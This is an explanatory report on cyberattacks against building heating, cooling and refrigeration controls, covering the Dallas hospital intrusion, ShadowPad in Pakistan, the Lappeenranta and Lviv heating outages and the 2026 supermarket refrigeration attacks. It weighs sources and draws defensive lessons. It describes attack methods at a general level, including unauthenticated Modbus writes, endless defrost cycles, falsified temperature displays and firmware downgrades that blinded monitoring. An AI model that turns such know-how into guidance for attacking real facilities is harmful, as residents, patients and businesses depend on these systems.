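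It is still unclear whether the attackers took any floor plans. The company's lawyers, Morrison & Foerster (2025), wrote to Iowa's attorney general that the stolen personal information largely concerned current and former employees and contractors. Their letter was a legal notice about personal data, so it would not necessarily have mentioned building plans. According to the letter, the intrusion began on February 1, 2023, almost eight months before the company noticed. A vendor's network can hold drawings of customers' buildings and logins for maintaining them, so an intruder with that much time could do more harm than the ransomware did here.

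### Why a criminal might choose a building, or avoid one

An owner who considers only money should pay if

ransom < chance that paying works × loss that paying would avoid

In rough terms, the Jägerwirt's owners weighed the €1,500 ransom against the cost of not paying. Brandstätter said that restoring the system after an earlier attack had cost several thousand euros, and that neither the police nor the insurer had helped. If the loss this time was €4,000, paying made sense as long as it had a better than 38% chance of working. The hotel was also full, on what PCMag described as the opening weekend of the winter season, so each hour without key cards was expensive.

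Criminals can therefore profit from small demands if they attack many victims. Tony Neate, a former British police officer, told The New York Times that attackers kept their demands low enough for victims to give in, and so had to launch dozens of attacks a day. Another commenter on Schneier's post calculated that a criminal who infects a thousand businesses and collects $1,800 from 20 of them would make $36,000.

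Buildings can be attractive targets for extortionists because a closed clinic or a cold school affects many people at once, and the owner cannot quickly move them elsewhere. Many building control systems are also exposed to the internet.

Taking over building controls is slower than encrypting files because each building has its own equipment and layout, while the same ransomware can run on thousands of office computers. The demand also has to reach the right person. In 2017, Schneier predicted that criminals would hold home thermostats to ransom, probably within a year. A reader objected that a thermostat has no good way to display the demand, so the victim would call a repair technician, who would replace it. Staff in a large building may also treat a failed pump as an ordinary breakdown unless the attackers make themselves known.

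Extortionists must be able to undo the damage, or at least seem able to, because victims have no reason to pay to restore a controller that is beyond repair. Threatening a clinic's ventilation probably also attracts more police attention than threatening its accounts.

Stolen data has none of these drawbacks and keeps its value after the victim has repaired everything. Comparitech's *Ransomware gang Qilin says it hacked Uvalde, Texas school district, stole data* reports that the gang later claimed to have stolen students' and employees' personal data in the Uvalde case and posted sample documents. The district said it had found no evidence of such a theft. In Jerome, the attackers threatened to expose student data. Both attacks seem to have been more disruptive because they affected building controls, but the public threats were about data.

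### What takes away the leverage

By preparing to run the building without its control system, an owner can reduce the expected loss that paying a ransom would avoid. Suppose closing a clinic for three days would cost $120,000 and paying a $50,000 ransom has an 80% chance of preventing the closure. Paying then avoids an expected loss of $96,000 and looks worthwhile. If staff can cut the loss to $30,000 by running the ventilation and doors by hand, paying avoids an expected loss of only $24,000, and the owner should refuse. These numbers are invented, but Cobb's account fits the pattern, since he credited the backup measures with enabling the company to refuse.

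Manual operation works only if the equipment has local switches and someone on site knows how to use them. Keeping it up for weeks, as staff had to in the locked KNX building in Germany, can also be tiring.

Clean copies of the controllers' programs, settings and schedules shorten the outage. Kroll reports that many owners lack backups of their BMS workstations and servers, and warns that this can prolong a failure of essential building systems. The copies need to be out of the attackers' reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that after the attacks on refrigeration systems in autumn 2026, US agencies advised owners to keep backups offline and offsite and to test them regularly.

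In December 2017, attackers encrypted much of the data of Idaho's Jerome school district and demanded four bitcoins, then worth about $65,000. The district refused to pay and used its backups to rebuild its servers, although the attack had damaged some of the backups. Nearly six weeks later, about 95% of its processes were working again, according to the Times-News article *Idaho school works to recover data weeks after cyberattack*.

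An intruder who has been inside for months, as at Johnson Controls, may have altered the programs before the owner copied them, so the owner also needs older copies. A copy is also useless if the controller will not accept it. The German firm had this problem until Limes recovered the key.

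## Attacks through operators' own computers: Dallas (2009) and Pakistan (2021)

In Dallas in 2009 and in Pakistan in 2021, intruders took over computers that operators used to run buildings. Adding the authentication that basic BACnet and Modbus lack would not stop an intruder who has taken over such a computer, because controllers must still accept its commands. The permissions that ASHRAE added to BACnet in 2024 would not help much either, because the computer needs permission to change setpoints.

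### The night guard in Dallas

Jesse William McGraw worked the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift as a contract security guard at the North Central Medical Plaza in Dallas. The tenants included the W.B. Carrell Memorial Clinic, an orthopedics and sports medicine clinic, and a surgery center on the first two floors. A computer in a locked room controlled the heating, ventilation and air conditioning for those two floors.

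On the night of February 12, 2009, McGraw got into that room and used the computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Security Guard, Who Hacked Into Hospital's Computer System, Is Sentenced* (2011). The department did not explain how he got past the lock. On this and other machines he installed a program that let him, or anyone with his account name and password, log in remotely. He logged in to the heating and cooling computer this way five times on April 13 and 14. He compromised more than 14 computers, including one at a nurses' station used to look up patients' records. He removed the antivirus software from some of these computers.

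McGraw led the Electronik Tribulation Army and admitted that he had planned to use the hospital computers to flood the websites of rival hacker groups with traffic. He had set the attack for July 4, which he called "Devil's Day". Security Magazine's *Security Guard Admits He Hacked Hospital PCs* (2010) describes the target as the building's heating and cooling system, but this is probably a mistake, since his admission concerned the rivals' websites.

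McGraw was caught because he and his followers boasted. One follower told Wesley McGrew, a security researcher at Mississippi State University, that he had hacked a hospital's heating and cooling. McGrew worked out that the follower was lying and that McGraw, the group's leader, had done it. As Dark Reading reported in 2009, McGrew found online screenshots of the controls for pumps and chillers serving the operating rooms, and contacted the Texas attorney general's office and the FBI. McGraw had also posted a video of himself breaking into the nurses' station computer, set to the theme from *Mission: Impossible*. Long after his release, in an interview for SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, he called the video "impossibly stupid" because it showed his face.

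FBI agents arrested McGraw, who had already given notice, on June 26, 2009, a week before his last shift. The clinic's IT staff found and cleaned the infected computers only after the arrest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arlington Security Guard Arrested on Federal Charges* (2009). By then he had had access to the heating and cooling computer for 19 weeks. If he had not boasted, he might well have kept his remote access after leaving the job.

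McGraw pleaded guilty in May 2010 to two counts of transmitting malicious code. In March 2011 Judge Jane Boyle sentenced him to 110 months in prison on each count, to be served concurrently. The maximum was 120 months. He also had to pay $31,881.75 in restitution and serve three years of supervised release, according to Dark Reading's *Hospital Hacker 'GhostExodus' Sentenced To 9 Years*.

### Did the cooling fail?

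The FBI and the prosecutors described the physical effects differently. In August 2010, Allyn Lynd of the FBI's Dallas office told a seminar for hospital staff that the intrusion had made the air conditioning fail for hours at a time, in temperatures above 100°F (38°C). He said nobody was hurt but the potential for harm was huge. The only source for his account is UC Davis' news report on the seminar, *Cyber Attacks Threaten Hospitals*.

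The prosecutors never claimed that much. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts Arlington Security Guard* (2009), they alleged that McGraw's malicious code gave him "the potential to modify" the system. At his sentencing, seven months after Lynd's talk, the department still wrote only that he could have affected patients and temperature-sensitive drugs. Prosecutors seeking a long sentence had good reason to mention real failures, unless they could not prove what had caused them.

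According to court documents cited by Security Magazine, hospital officials had noticed problems with their heating and cooling units and could not understand why none of the alarms had gone off. Around the same time, screenshots appeared online showing a test alarm for the surgery unit set to "inactive".

The cooling probably failed at some point, and tampering with the alarm settings would explain why no alarm sounded. It is much less clear that McGraw stopped the cooling on purpose. He needed his access to the computers to stay unnoticed until July, and a hot operating room attracts attention. His software may have disturbed the control program by accident, or the units may have broken down on their own. If he did cause the failures, even unintentionally, this is the earliest case in the public record of an intruder cutting off a building's cooling. A tally of such cases should list it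 as a proven intrusion with a disputed physical effect.

### ShadowPad in Pakistan

In mid-October 2021, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found a backdoor called ShadowPad on computers at a telecommunications company in Pakistan. A backdoor gives an outsider lasting access to a machine. Some of the infected machines were engineering computers, which technicians use to write programs and load them onto the controllers in the company's building automation systems.

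Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Attacks on industrial control systems using ShadowPad* (2022) traces the campaign back to March 2021. The campaign also affected manufacturers in Pakistan, a telecommunications company in Afghanistan and a port in Malaysia. At several of the victims, the attackers got in through a known flaw in Microsoft Exchange, which is email server software. Kaspersky had no evidence that they did this every time, so it remains uncertain how they got into the Pakistani company.

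Once inside, they stole the login for at least one account in each organization and used it to reach other machines. ShadowPad ran disguised as legitimate software. At first the intruders typed commands by hand to look for other computers on the network and collect documents. Later they spread a script that repeated nearly the same steps automatically every day.

Kaspersky described no interference with the building. Its researchers did not know the attackers' final goal and thought it was "probably data harvesting".

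Dark Reading's *China-Backed APT Pwns Building-Automation Systems With ProxyLogon* presents the takeover of building systems as part of the attackers' "end goal", which goes well beyond Kaspersky's technical findings. Kaspersky contributed to the confusion by calling the engineering computers the "point of infiltration" in its press release, *APT uses ShadowPad backdoor and MS Exchange vulnerability* (2022). Its technical report says that several of the attacks began at the mail server, and says only that the engineering computers were among the infected machines. The intruders may have sought out these computers or infected them while spreading through the network with stolen logins. Kaspersky noted that it often sees accidental infections on building systems.

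Kaspersky had "a high degree of confidence" that a Chinese-speaking group was responsible. It linked the victims mainly by the attackers' nearly unique combination of methods, especially the sequence of commands. ShadowPad alone would not be enough to identify the group, because several Chinese-speaking groups use it. Two of the tools matched ones that other researchers had connected to HAFNIUM, a group known for attacks on Exchange servers, but Kaspersky considered this too little evidence to name HAFNIUM with confidence.

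Kaspersky described the attackers as Chinese-speaking but did not write that the Chinese government was behind the attacks, so Dark Reading's terms "China-Backed" and "state-sponsored" go beyond the published evidence. ShadowPad is well documented, and the accounting firm PwC had separately analyzed some versions of it, but no one besides Kaspersky seems to have confirmed the infections in the building systems. Kaspersky sells monitoring for this kind of computer.

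### Why an engineering computer makes a quiet foothold

An engineering computer, unlike a field controller, is usually an ordinary PC, so an intruder can use ordinary malware on it. It is often connected both to the controllers and to the office network or an integrator.

Few people check a BMS for intruders. A later Security Magazine article about hospitals says that an outside company often manages the BMS remotely and watches for "flashing lights", such as a boiler that has shut down. Its staff would have no reason to notice an intruder who set off no such alerts. In Dallas the intruder went undetected for over four months, and in Pakistan the backdoor may have been in place since March, seven months before Kaspersky found it.

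The files on such a machine can also be worth stealing. Kaspersky warned that building systems could be a source of highly confidential information and a way into better protected networks. An intruder who tried to extort ENE Systems, the heating contractor of Boston Children's Hospital, showed DataBreaches.net schematics and wiring diagrams taken from inside the contractor's network, some for particular floors of the hospital. According to *Attack on HVAC vendor gave threat actor access to Boston Children's Hospital* (2021), the intruder claimed to have a diagram for every floor. The site was also concerned that the intruder could shut off alarms, but did not confirm this.

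### Target's cooling was not the way in

The thieves who breached Target in 2013 entered with the login of a refrigeration contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services of Pennsylvania. No published evidence shows that they reached the stores' heating, cooling or refrigeration controls, so the breach does not belong in the lists of attacks on building systems where it often appears.

The mistake began as a security expert's guess. In February 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs named the contractor, Fazio, and the expert speculated to him about why such a company would have access to Target's network. The expert said large retailers commonly have a vendor who monitors energy use and temperatures, according to ACHR News' *Target Credit Card Info Stolen Using HVACR Contractor's Network Access* (2014). The next day Krebs on Security (2014) added a reply from Fazio. The company wrote in its *Statement on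 Target data breach* that it did not monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration remotely, and that it used its connection only for electronic billing, contract submission and project management.

Fazio had an interest in playing down its role. A US Senate committee's staff gave a similar account that March, which the law firm Wiggin and Dana summarized in *"Kill Chain" Analysis of Target Data Breach Is a Chilling Read*. But CBS News noted that the staff relied on press reports and published analyses, so their account does not independently confirm Fazio's. Still, Fazio's statement was specific, and Target could easily have contradicted it.

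The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) estimates that the thieves took the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers. The Star Tribune reported that they apparently moved from a less sensitive part of the network to the areas that stored customer data, which suggested to the committee's staff that Target had not isolated those areas properly.

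### Protecting a computer that can command the building

Physical access matters more for these computers than for most, since one machine can control a whole floor. The Dallas building had a locked room, but McGraw was one of the people guarding it, and his job was to confront strangers at night. In a more recent American case, hospital staff confronted a man who allegedly walked in and put malware on a computer in August 2024, according to Security Affairs' *CEO of cybersecurity firm charged with installing malware on hospital systems*.

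An owner can plan for this by having someone other than the guards review the records of who opened the room. McGraw was at the computer at 1:19 a.m., when no technician was likely to be working. Encrypting the disk and blocking removable drives would also have slowed him down, although a guard on an eight-hour night shift has time to try other methods.

Monitoring should work better on an engineering computer than on an office PC, because an engineering computer does the same few jobs every week. In Dallas, a missing antivirus program or a new remote-access program should have stood out. So should a new daily task in Pakistan, or a building computer that had begun searching the network for other machines. Kaspersky, which sells such monitoring, advises owners to monitor these computers constantly, and the evidence from both cases supports the advice. Getting someone to act on the warnings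 is harder. A Target executive told the Senate committee that the company's security staff had seen and evaluated some of the intruders' activity, but the thieves still stole the data.

The Dallas attack also shows that if an alarm's settings are on the computer that controls the cooling, whoever takes over that computer can turn off both. A thermometer in the operating suite with its own alarm and phone line would have warned staff regardless of what the workstation showed, whether the cause was an intruder or a broken compressor.

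Segmentation needs to work in both directions. An intruder on the mail server or an employee's PC should have no route to the engineering computers. Those computers also need their own accounts, since a stolen company login that works on both sides of the barrier defeats much of its purpose. The engineering computers, in turn, should not be able to open connections to office servers or arbitrary internet addresses. A backdoor like ShadowPad has to contact its operators' servers to be useful, so blocking outgoing traffic might have left it idle even after infection.

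In Dallas, segmentation could not have stopped McGraw in February, because he was sitting at the keyboard. It might have stopped the five remote logins in April, depending on where he made them from. Any exception for an integrator's support connection reopens part of the route, so the owner should keep that connection off until somebody needs it and limit it to the equipment the integrator maintains.

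## Heating cut off in Lappeenranta (2016) and Lviv (2024)

Network attacks cut off the heating of apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland, in 2016 and in Lviv, Ukraine, in 2024. In Lviv the attackers had apparently been inside the heating company's network for nine months. In Lappeenranta, whoever caused the failure probably did not know that heating was involved.

### Controllers that kept restarting

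Two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, in southeastern Finland, lost their central heating and hot water. According to OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016), which summarizes a Security Ledger report, the control system gave strange alarms and restarted every few minutes, and staff at Valtia, the company that managed the buildings, could not reach it remotely.

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send traffic at once to overload a system, cut off the heating in Lappeenranta. No account describes anyone changing a setpoint. The controllers, made by Fidelix, reacted to the traffic by rebooting repeatedly, so the heating never worked, according to Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter*.

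A heating controller is a small computer that often uses the same processor for the network and the heating. The processor has to receive and inspect each packet before discarding it, so a flood of traffic leaves little time for the program that reads temperatures and moves valves. Many controllers also have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the machine when its main program stops responding. Restarting can fix a frozen program, but during a flood the traffic continues after the restart, so the controller freezes again before it has done much heating.

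This is probably what happened in Lappeenranta, although no source mentions a watchdog. *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), the annual security review of the Finnish communications regulator Viestintävirasto, attributes the failure to automation systems that could not withstand the extra traffic. The Register's *Finns chilling as DDoS knocks out building control system* (2016) attributes it instead to controllers that lost their internet connection and kept rebooting to get it back. If so, the designers had made the heating controllers stop heating when they lost their connection.

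Field controllers can normally keep a building running when the operators' screens fail, but here the flood of traffic hit the controllers themselves. ITPro's *DDoS attacks leave Finland housing without heating* reports that many Finns asked why the heating needed the internet at all. The heating did not need it, and Valtia, quoted by Paganini (2016) in *What does a DDoS with everyday life?*, explained that the connection carried alarms.

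A technician visited the buildings and disconnected the equipment from the internet until someone could filter the traffic. IBTimes UK's *Hackers leave Finnish residents cold after DDoS attack knocks out heating* reports that the heating worked again once the equipment was offline. An article from The Hacker News, reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, adds that staff switched the heating to manual operation and later put the systems back online behind a firewall. Finding the cause took longer than fixing it because the maintenance staff had little or no training in network attacks.

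The published durations range from about two days to more than a week. Valtia's chief executive, Simo Rounela, estimated that the attack ran from late October to Thursday, November 3. ITPro reported that it started at noon on November 1, and The Register reported that residents were without heat for more than a week. Even two days would be exceptional. According to Viestintävirasto, only about 2% of the denial-of-service attacks seen in Finland that year lasted over an hour, although attackers can run several short ones in a row.

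### Target or tool?

Viestintävirasto concluded that the criminals had no interest in the controllers and used them as a convenient tool to attack somebody outside Finland. ITPro, however, called the incident a targeted attack on the building management system.

The regulator's review describes two ways to use other people's devices like this. An attacker can hijack them to form a botnet, a group of machines that send traffic on command. In a reflection attack, the attacker doesn't break into the devices but sends them ordinary queries with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that their replies go to the victim. The review doesn't specify which method the attackers used in Lappeenranta. Reflection would explain why the controllers themselves had so much traffic to handle. Some press reports blamed Mirai, a botnet made up largely of hijacked cameras and similar devices, but the regulator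 discusses Mirai separately and does not connect it with the two buildings.

The regulator's account is more convincing. Two apartment buildings make an odd target, and no account mentions a ransom demand or a claim of responsibility. The regulator's account also fits an earlier case in the same review. In May 2016 a news report described criminals who had broken into the unprotected remote controls of refrigeration systems at Finnish ice rinks to get at the phone connection, which they used to send text messages to premium-rate services. Such messages cost some device owners as much as €10,000 that year.

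An accidental outage is in one way more worrying than a deliberate one, because being an unlikely target does not protect an owner from it. Antti Koskinen of Fidelix said there had been other attacks in Finland before Lappeenranta. Two years later, a survey by the regulator still found more than 2,000 unprotected building automation systems on Finnish networks, Metropolitan.fi reported.

### Nine months inside a heating company

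Lviv's municipal heating company, Lvivteploenergo, pipes hot water to the city's districts. Some of the heat passes into a building's radiators and taps through an individual heating point, a small station of valves, pumps and heat exchangers. The controllers at these points belong to the utility rather than the building's owner, but they do much the same job as the ones in Lappeenranta.

At 2 a.m. on January 23, 2024, 324 heating points in Lviv's Sykhiv district stopped working, according to UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating due to a hacker attack* (2024). The heating company blamed hackers that day, while the mayor spoke more cautiously of suspected outside interference.

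The American company Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, published the detailed account in July. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) drew on information from a cyber center within the Security Service of Ukraine. The investigation found that the attackers may have got in on April 17, 2023, through a flaw in an internet-facing router. Within days they had installed a hidden web page that let them return. They stole login credentials in November and December. On January 22, the day the attack began, they opened connections to internet addresses in Moscow.

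The router, four management servers and the heating controllers were on a poorly segmented network, and the controllers accept write commands from any computer that can reach them. The attackers could therefore send Modbus commands directly to the controllers from their own machines. They also replaced the software on the ENCO controllers with an older version that lacked the monitoring features the company relied on, so the company could no longer see the controllers' readings.

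The heat failed because the controllers were working from false measurements. A controller does not send more heat when it registers the water as warm enough, and Dragos wrote in a later summary that false temperature readings had kept the heating equipment from activating. The two accounts differ on where the commands came from. According to the later one, the malware was on a computer belonging to the ENCO system, not on the attackers' own machines.

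The attackers did not try to destroy the controllers, which is probably why recovery was quick. Staff had restarted 175 of the 324 heating points by 9:30 a.m., about one every two and a half minutes, so the company must have had many crews out or restarted some points remotely. It is unclear from the accounts which it did.

### How many buildings, and for how long?

Local reports and Dragos give quite different pictures of the outage.

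| Source | Extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| City council and utility, January 23 | 324 heating points | 175 restored by 9:30 a.m.; the rest planned for 9 p.m. |
| Mayor | Some residents of Sykhiv | Heat back, hot water 30% restored |
| Dragos | Over 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days |
| Ukraine's security service | More than 600 households | "Quickly neutralized" |

The figure of 600 households, given to The Record and reported in *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, is almost certainly wrong, since it would mean fewer than two apartments per heating point. A figure of 600 buildings fits the 324 heating points if a typical point serves two buildings. But Graham and colleagues also wrote that the company's facility "fed" over 600 buildings, which might include buildings that didn't lose heat.

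The often repeated figure of 100,000 people is the population of Sykhiv, according to LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024). Dragos later reported it as about 100,000 customers without heat. If all 600 buildings lost heat, 100,000 people would mean about 167 per building, which is plausible for large apartment blocks, but the mayor's reference to "some residents" suggests a lower number.

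The reported durations are harder to reconcile. Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack* quotes the mayor, Andriy Sadovyi, saying the failure happened "last night", so heat was apparently back within a day. Dragos's figure of two days may cover the whole repair, including the hot water and the controllers' software. Most residents probably lost heat for less than a day, and some probably lost hot water for longer.

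### Was FrostyGoop the tool?

FrostyGoop is a Windows program that Dragos found in April 2024, three months after the attack. It follows a list of instructions to connect to a device and read or change values in the device's Modbus registers. No antivirus product flagged it at the time. Dragos called it the ninth known malware built for industrial control systems and the first to use Modbus to produce a physical effect.

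Nobody has published direct evidence that FrostyGoop ran in Lviv. Dragos first thought, with low confidence, that the program was for testing, but changed its view after learning of the attack. A file found with the program held the address of an ENCO device and commands that only read data. From this Dragos concluded with moderate confidence that, before the Lviv attack, somebody had used FrostyGoop on ENCO controllers open to the internet. The link to Lviv is an inference from the same make of controller and protocol. Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* says only that the program was "likely used".

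Members of SCADASEC, a mailing list for industrial security specialists, dispute other parts of Dragos's account besides its claims about the malware. Trout's *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident* presents both sides. The members said the outage affected 324 heating units, half of which were back within six hours and all within 13. They objected that the address in the file belonged to a device in Romania and that Shodan showed no exposed ENCO devices in Lviv. They also argued that ENCO devices could not have turned off the heat because they mainly read heat meters and send the figures to a server.

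The objection about Romania is good because it removes the only physical trace that might have tied the program to the city. The Shodan objection is weak because, on Dragos's account, the attackers came in through the router, so the controllers didn't need to be exposed. The argument about meters is not decisive. Graham and colleagues cite the manufacturer's instructions, which describe process control for district heating and hot water. Dragos's later diagram shows both ENCO controllers and ENCO meter readers, so the name probably covers both.

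Trout, which sells a rival kind of protection, examined the program and found a basic Modbus tool, far simpler than state-built malware. That seems right, but it is weak evidence that the attackers used something else, because a simple tool was enough. Trout also says Dragos linked the attack to the Russian state, whereas The Record reported that Dragos did not attribute the malware to any group.

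Later accounts add little confirmation. Unit 42's *FrostyGoop's Zoom-In*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzes the program separately but takes the events in Lviv from published reporting. *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attacks, follows Dragos's account. The attack on the company is well supported, since both the utility and the security service confirmed it. The evidence for the Modbus commands comes from a Ukrainian investigation that only Dragos has described in detail. FrostyGoop's part in the attack is plausible but unproven. This uncertainty matters little to defenders, because any program that supports Modbus could have sent the same commands.

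### What the attackers had to know

In Lappeenranta the attackers needed only a list of internet addresses that would respond. In Lviv they needed a way through the router, working credentials, and knowledge of which older software would stop the operators from monitoring the system. They also had to work out which registers held the temperatures, because a Modbus device stores numbers without recording what they represent. The months between the break-in and the attack would have been enough time for this, though nobody has shown how the attackers used them.

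Authentication would have done little to stop the attack in Lappeenranta, because a controller still has to process each message it rejects. A firewall in front of the controllers would probably have been enough, and Valtia said a firewall easily stops such attacks. A controller that held its valves in the last safe position while it restarted would also have kept the radiators more or less warm.

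In Lviv a firewall alone might not have helped, because the attackers had taken over the device at the edge of the network. Segmentation would have helped if it had let only a few named computers reach the controllers. Authenticated commands would have stopped messages sent from the attackers' own machines, but not from a hijacked ENCO computer, which the attackers used if Dragos's later account is right. The controllers could also have blocked the installation of older software.

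Dragos sells monitoring, but the argument for it is strong in this case. Its existing alerts for a first-time write to a device, or for a write from outside the network, did not depend on recognizing FrostyGoop. Operators still need staff on duty overnight to act on them.

### How fast a building cools

Once the heating stops, a building's temperature falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

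indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + (starting indoor temperature − outdoor temperature) × e^(−t/τ)

t is the number of hours without heat, and τ is the heat the building stores per degree divided by the heat it loses per hour per degree. Heavy concrete walls and good insulation increase τ. The table shows how long rooms take to fall from 20°C to 15°C, assuming τ is 40 hours for a light building and 120 for a heavy one. The calculation does not include warmth from people and cooking, which slows the fall.

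| Outdoor temperature | Light building | Heavy building |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 12 hours | 35 hours |
| −5°C | 9 hours | 27 hours |
| −20°C | 5 hours | 16 hours |

The dispute over how long the heating was off in Lviv therefore matters to residents. If it was −5°C outside, a heavy building would cool to about 17°C after the 13 hours given by SCADASEC, which is uncomfortable but tolerable, and to about 12°C after the 48 hours given by Dragos.

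By the same arithmetic, the longest estimate for Lappeenranta is doubtful. After a week without any heat at 0°C outside, even a heavy building would fall to about 5°C, and residents would have had to leave. Metropolitan.fi mentions moving residents only as something a longer failure would require. Either the outage lasted closer to two days or some heat got through between restarts.

Showers can go cold almost at once when the heating fails, because a building's walls store no hot water for the taps. This can be a useful warning, since residents will complain long before the rooms are dangerous. Staff have hours to respond in an apartment block, far longer than in a compute hall. Lvivteploenergo used those hours to restart more than half of its heating points before most offices opened. In Lappeenranta, the time ran out before anyone thought to disconnect two buildings from the internet.

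## The attacks on refrigeration controllers in autumn 2026

On the night of Sunday, October 11, 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites, mostly supermarkets, and made freezers and cold rooms heat their contents. This is the largest documented case of remote tampering with cooling. Three weeks later, a second wave of attacks hit stores in other European countries. Many of the French controllers were connected directly to the internet, whereas the attackers in Lviv had to get through a router and learn how one company's system worked.

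### What a refrigeration controller does

In a typical supermarket, each freezer, chilled cabinet or cold room has its own field controller. A supervisory controller logs the temperatures, sends alarms, schedules defrosting and passes on new setpoints, and technicians can operate it through a web page. The American company Copeland makes one called the XWEB Pro, which typically sends its commands as Modbus messages over a serial line, according to Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities*. A field controller on that line cannot check who sent a command.

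A chiller plant has the same layers, and whoever controls its supervisory controller can likewise raise a setpoint that the machines below will hold. The main difference is that freezers need defrosting. Moisture from the air freezes onto a freezer's cooling coil and eventually blocks it, so the controller regularly stops the cooling and warms the coil, often with an electric heater. A defrost that never ends therefore adds heat to the food. An ordinary chiller plant has no such heater, so raising its setpoint just lets the building warm up.

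European food-safety rules require supermarkets to keep time-stamped temperature records and have an alarm for abnormal rises, Infosecurity Magazine reported. An internet connection is a cheap way to meet both requirements, and it lets the refrigeration contractor diagnose a fault without a visit. Vendors often write remote access into their contracts, according to NPR's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack*. Contractors often connect the controllers through separate mobile-phone modems, as *Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs* (2026) describes, so the connection bypasses the store's firewall and its IT staff never see it.

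Insurance may be another reason. After the attack, CERT-FR, the emergency response team of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, advised owners to check their insurance contracts before cutting off the data their contractor receives, according to Imaz Press' *Cyberattaque contre la chaîne du froid* (2026).

### What Claroty had already found

Claroty, a company that sells security for industrial systems, had reported flaws in two of the makes of controller that the attackers later took over. It found three flaws in the AK-SM 800A, a supervisory controller made by the Danish company Danfoss. One let an outsider get past the administrator's password, another let an intruder run commands on the controller's operating system, and the third could crash the management page. The flaws became public in March and August 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Suspects Cyberattack After Freezers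 at Six US Military Bases*, and Danfoss fixed all three in new firmware.

In August 2026, Claroty demonstrated at the security conference DEF CON that an intruder with access to this controller could turn off the cooling while the screen showed false temperatures. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a Shodan search that month still found 3,726 of these controllers on the public internet.

The researchers found 23 flaws in Copeland's XWEB Pro and rated 21 of them as high-severity. CISA published an advisory about them, *Copeland XWEB and XWEB Pro* (2026), on February 26, 2026, and knew of no exploitation at that time. Copeland released a fix. In the laboratory, Claroty connected an XWEB Pro to a field controller and made the controller display any temperature they chose between −50°C and 110°C. In a separate test, they turned off the cooling fans while the display continued to show the probe's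 real measurement.

The false display is the more worrying result, because staff would have no reason to open the freezer. Refindustry also covered flaws that Claroty found in an air-conditioning controller used in data centers.

### Freezers at US military stores

The first suspected attacks came before the French ones, in late August 2026, when freezers failed within days of each other at six or more commissaries, the grocery stores on US military bases, from California to Rhode Island. Fort Huachuca in Arizona wrote on Facebook that its freezer "went into defrost mode where it heated up all the food", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon probes commissary freezer failures as possible hack* (2026).

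Two months later, four officials told Reuters that the Pentagon was treating the failures as a suspected hack (Satter, Vicens and Stewart, 2026, *Exclusive-Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say*). The Defense Criminal Investigative Service is leading the investigation, a unit of Cyber Command is involved, and Army investigators are in contact with French police.

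The timing and the defrosting resemble those of the French attack. But one agency runs all the commissaries, so a faulty update or a contractor's mistake could also have affected several stores at once, and a defrost can go wrong without an intruder. Officials have not named a cause or a culprit, and nobody has established which make of controller the stores used. A list of intrusions should mark these cases as suspected.

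### The night of October 11

The attackers worked overnight, while the French stores were empty. They started defrosts with no time limit, raised the defrost temperatures and turned off the temperature probe alarms, according to Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados*, which draws on a summary by The Hacker News. Some equipment caught fire.

Charles Dezon, who manages an Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, thought the attack there began at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded at 4 a.m. Dezon told Le Monde that the cold room had reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. Sprinkler heads usually open only at 57°C or more, so the air near the ceiling was probably hotter still.

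Le Monde also reported that a technician at a supermarket near Bordeaux, possibly the same one, had watched several settings change every second. No person could type that fast, so the attackers must have used a program, which would also explain how they reached hundreds of stores in one night.

CERT-FR published an alert on October 12 covering two families of Danfoss controllers, the AK-SM and AK-SC series. The next day it added the xweb controllers sold under the names Copeland and Dixell, an Italian brand that Copeland owns. CERT-FR gave no version numbers, flaw identifiers or technical traces of the attackers, so owners had to look for changed settings and odd behavior, as Romania's cybersecurity agency pointed out in Gândul's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice*.

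### How many stores, how much food and how hot?

Published counts of the affected French stores doubled within days, mostly because victims were still coming forward. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026) gave the first count, citing the news agency AFP. The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* carried Reuters' count. Two days later, *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reported 700. Laurence's *Cyberattaque des frigos* gives the count by chain, and CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) gives the official count.

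| Date | Source | Sites affected in France |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 | AFP | 150 to 200 Intermarché stores and nearly 100 U stores |
| October 13 | Reuters | At least 350 |
| October 15 | Kovacs | About 700 |
| October 21 | Laurence | At least 300 Intermarché and Netto, about 80 Carrefour, about 30 Monoprix, fewer than 100 U, several Leclerc |
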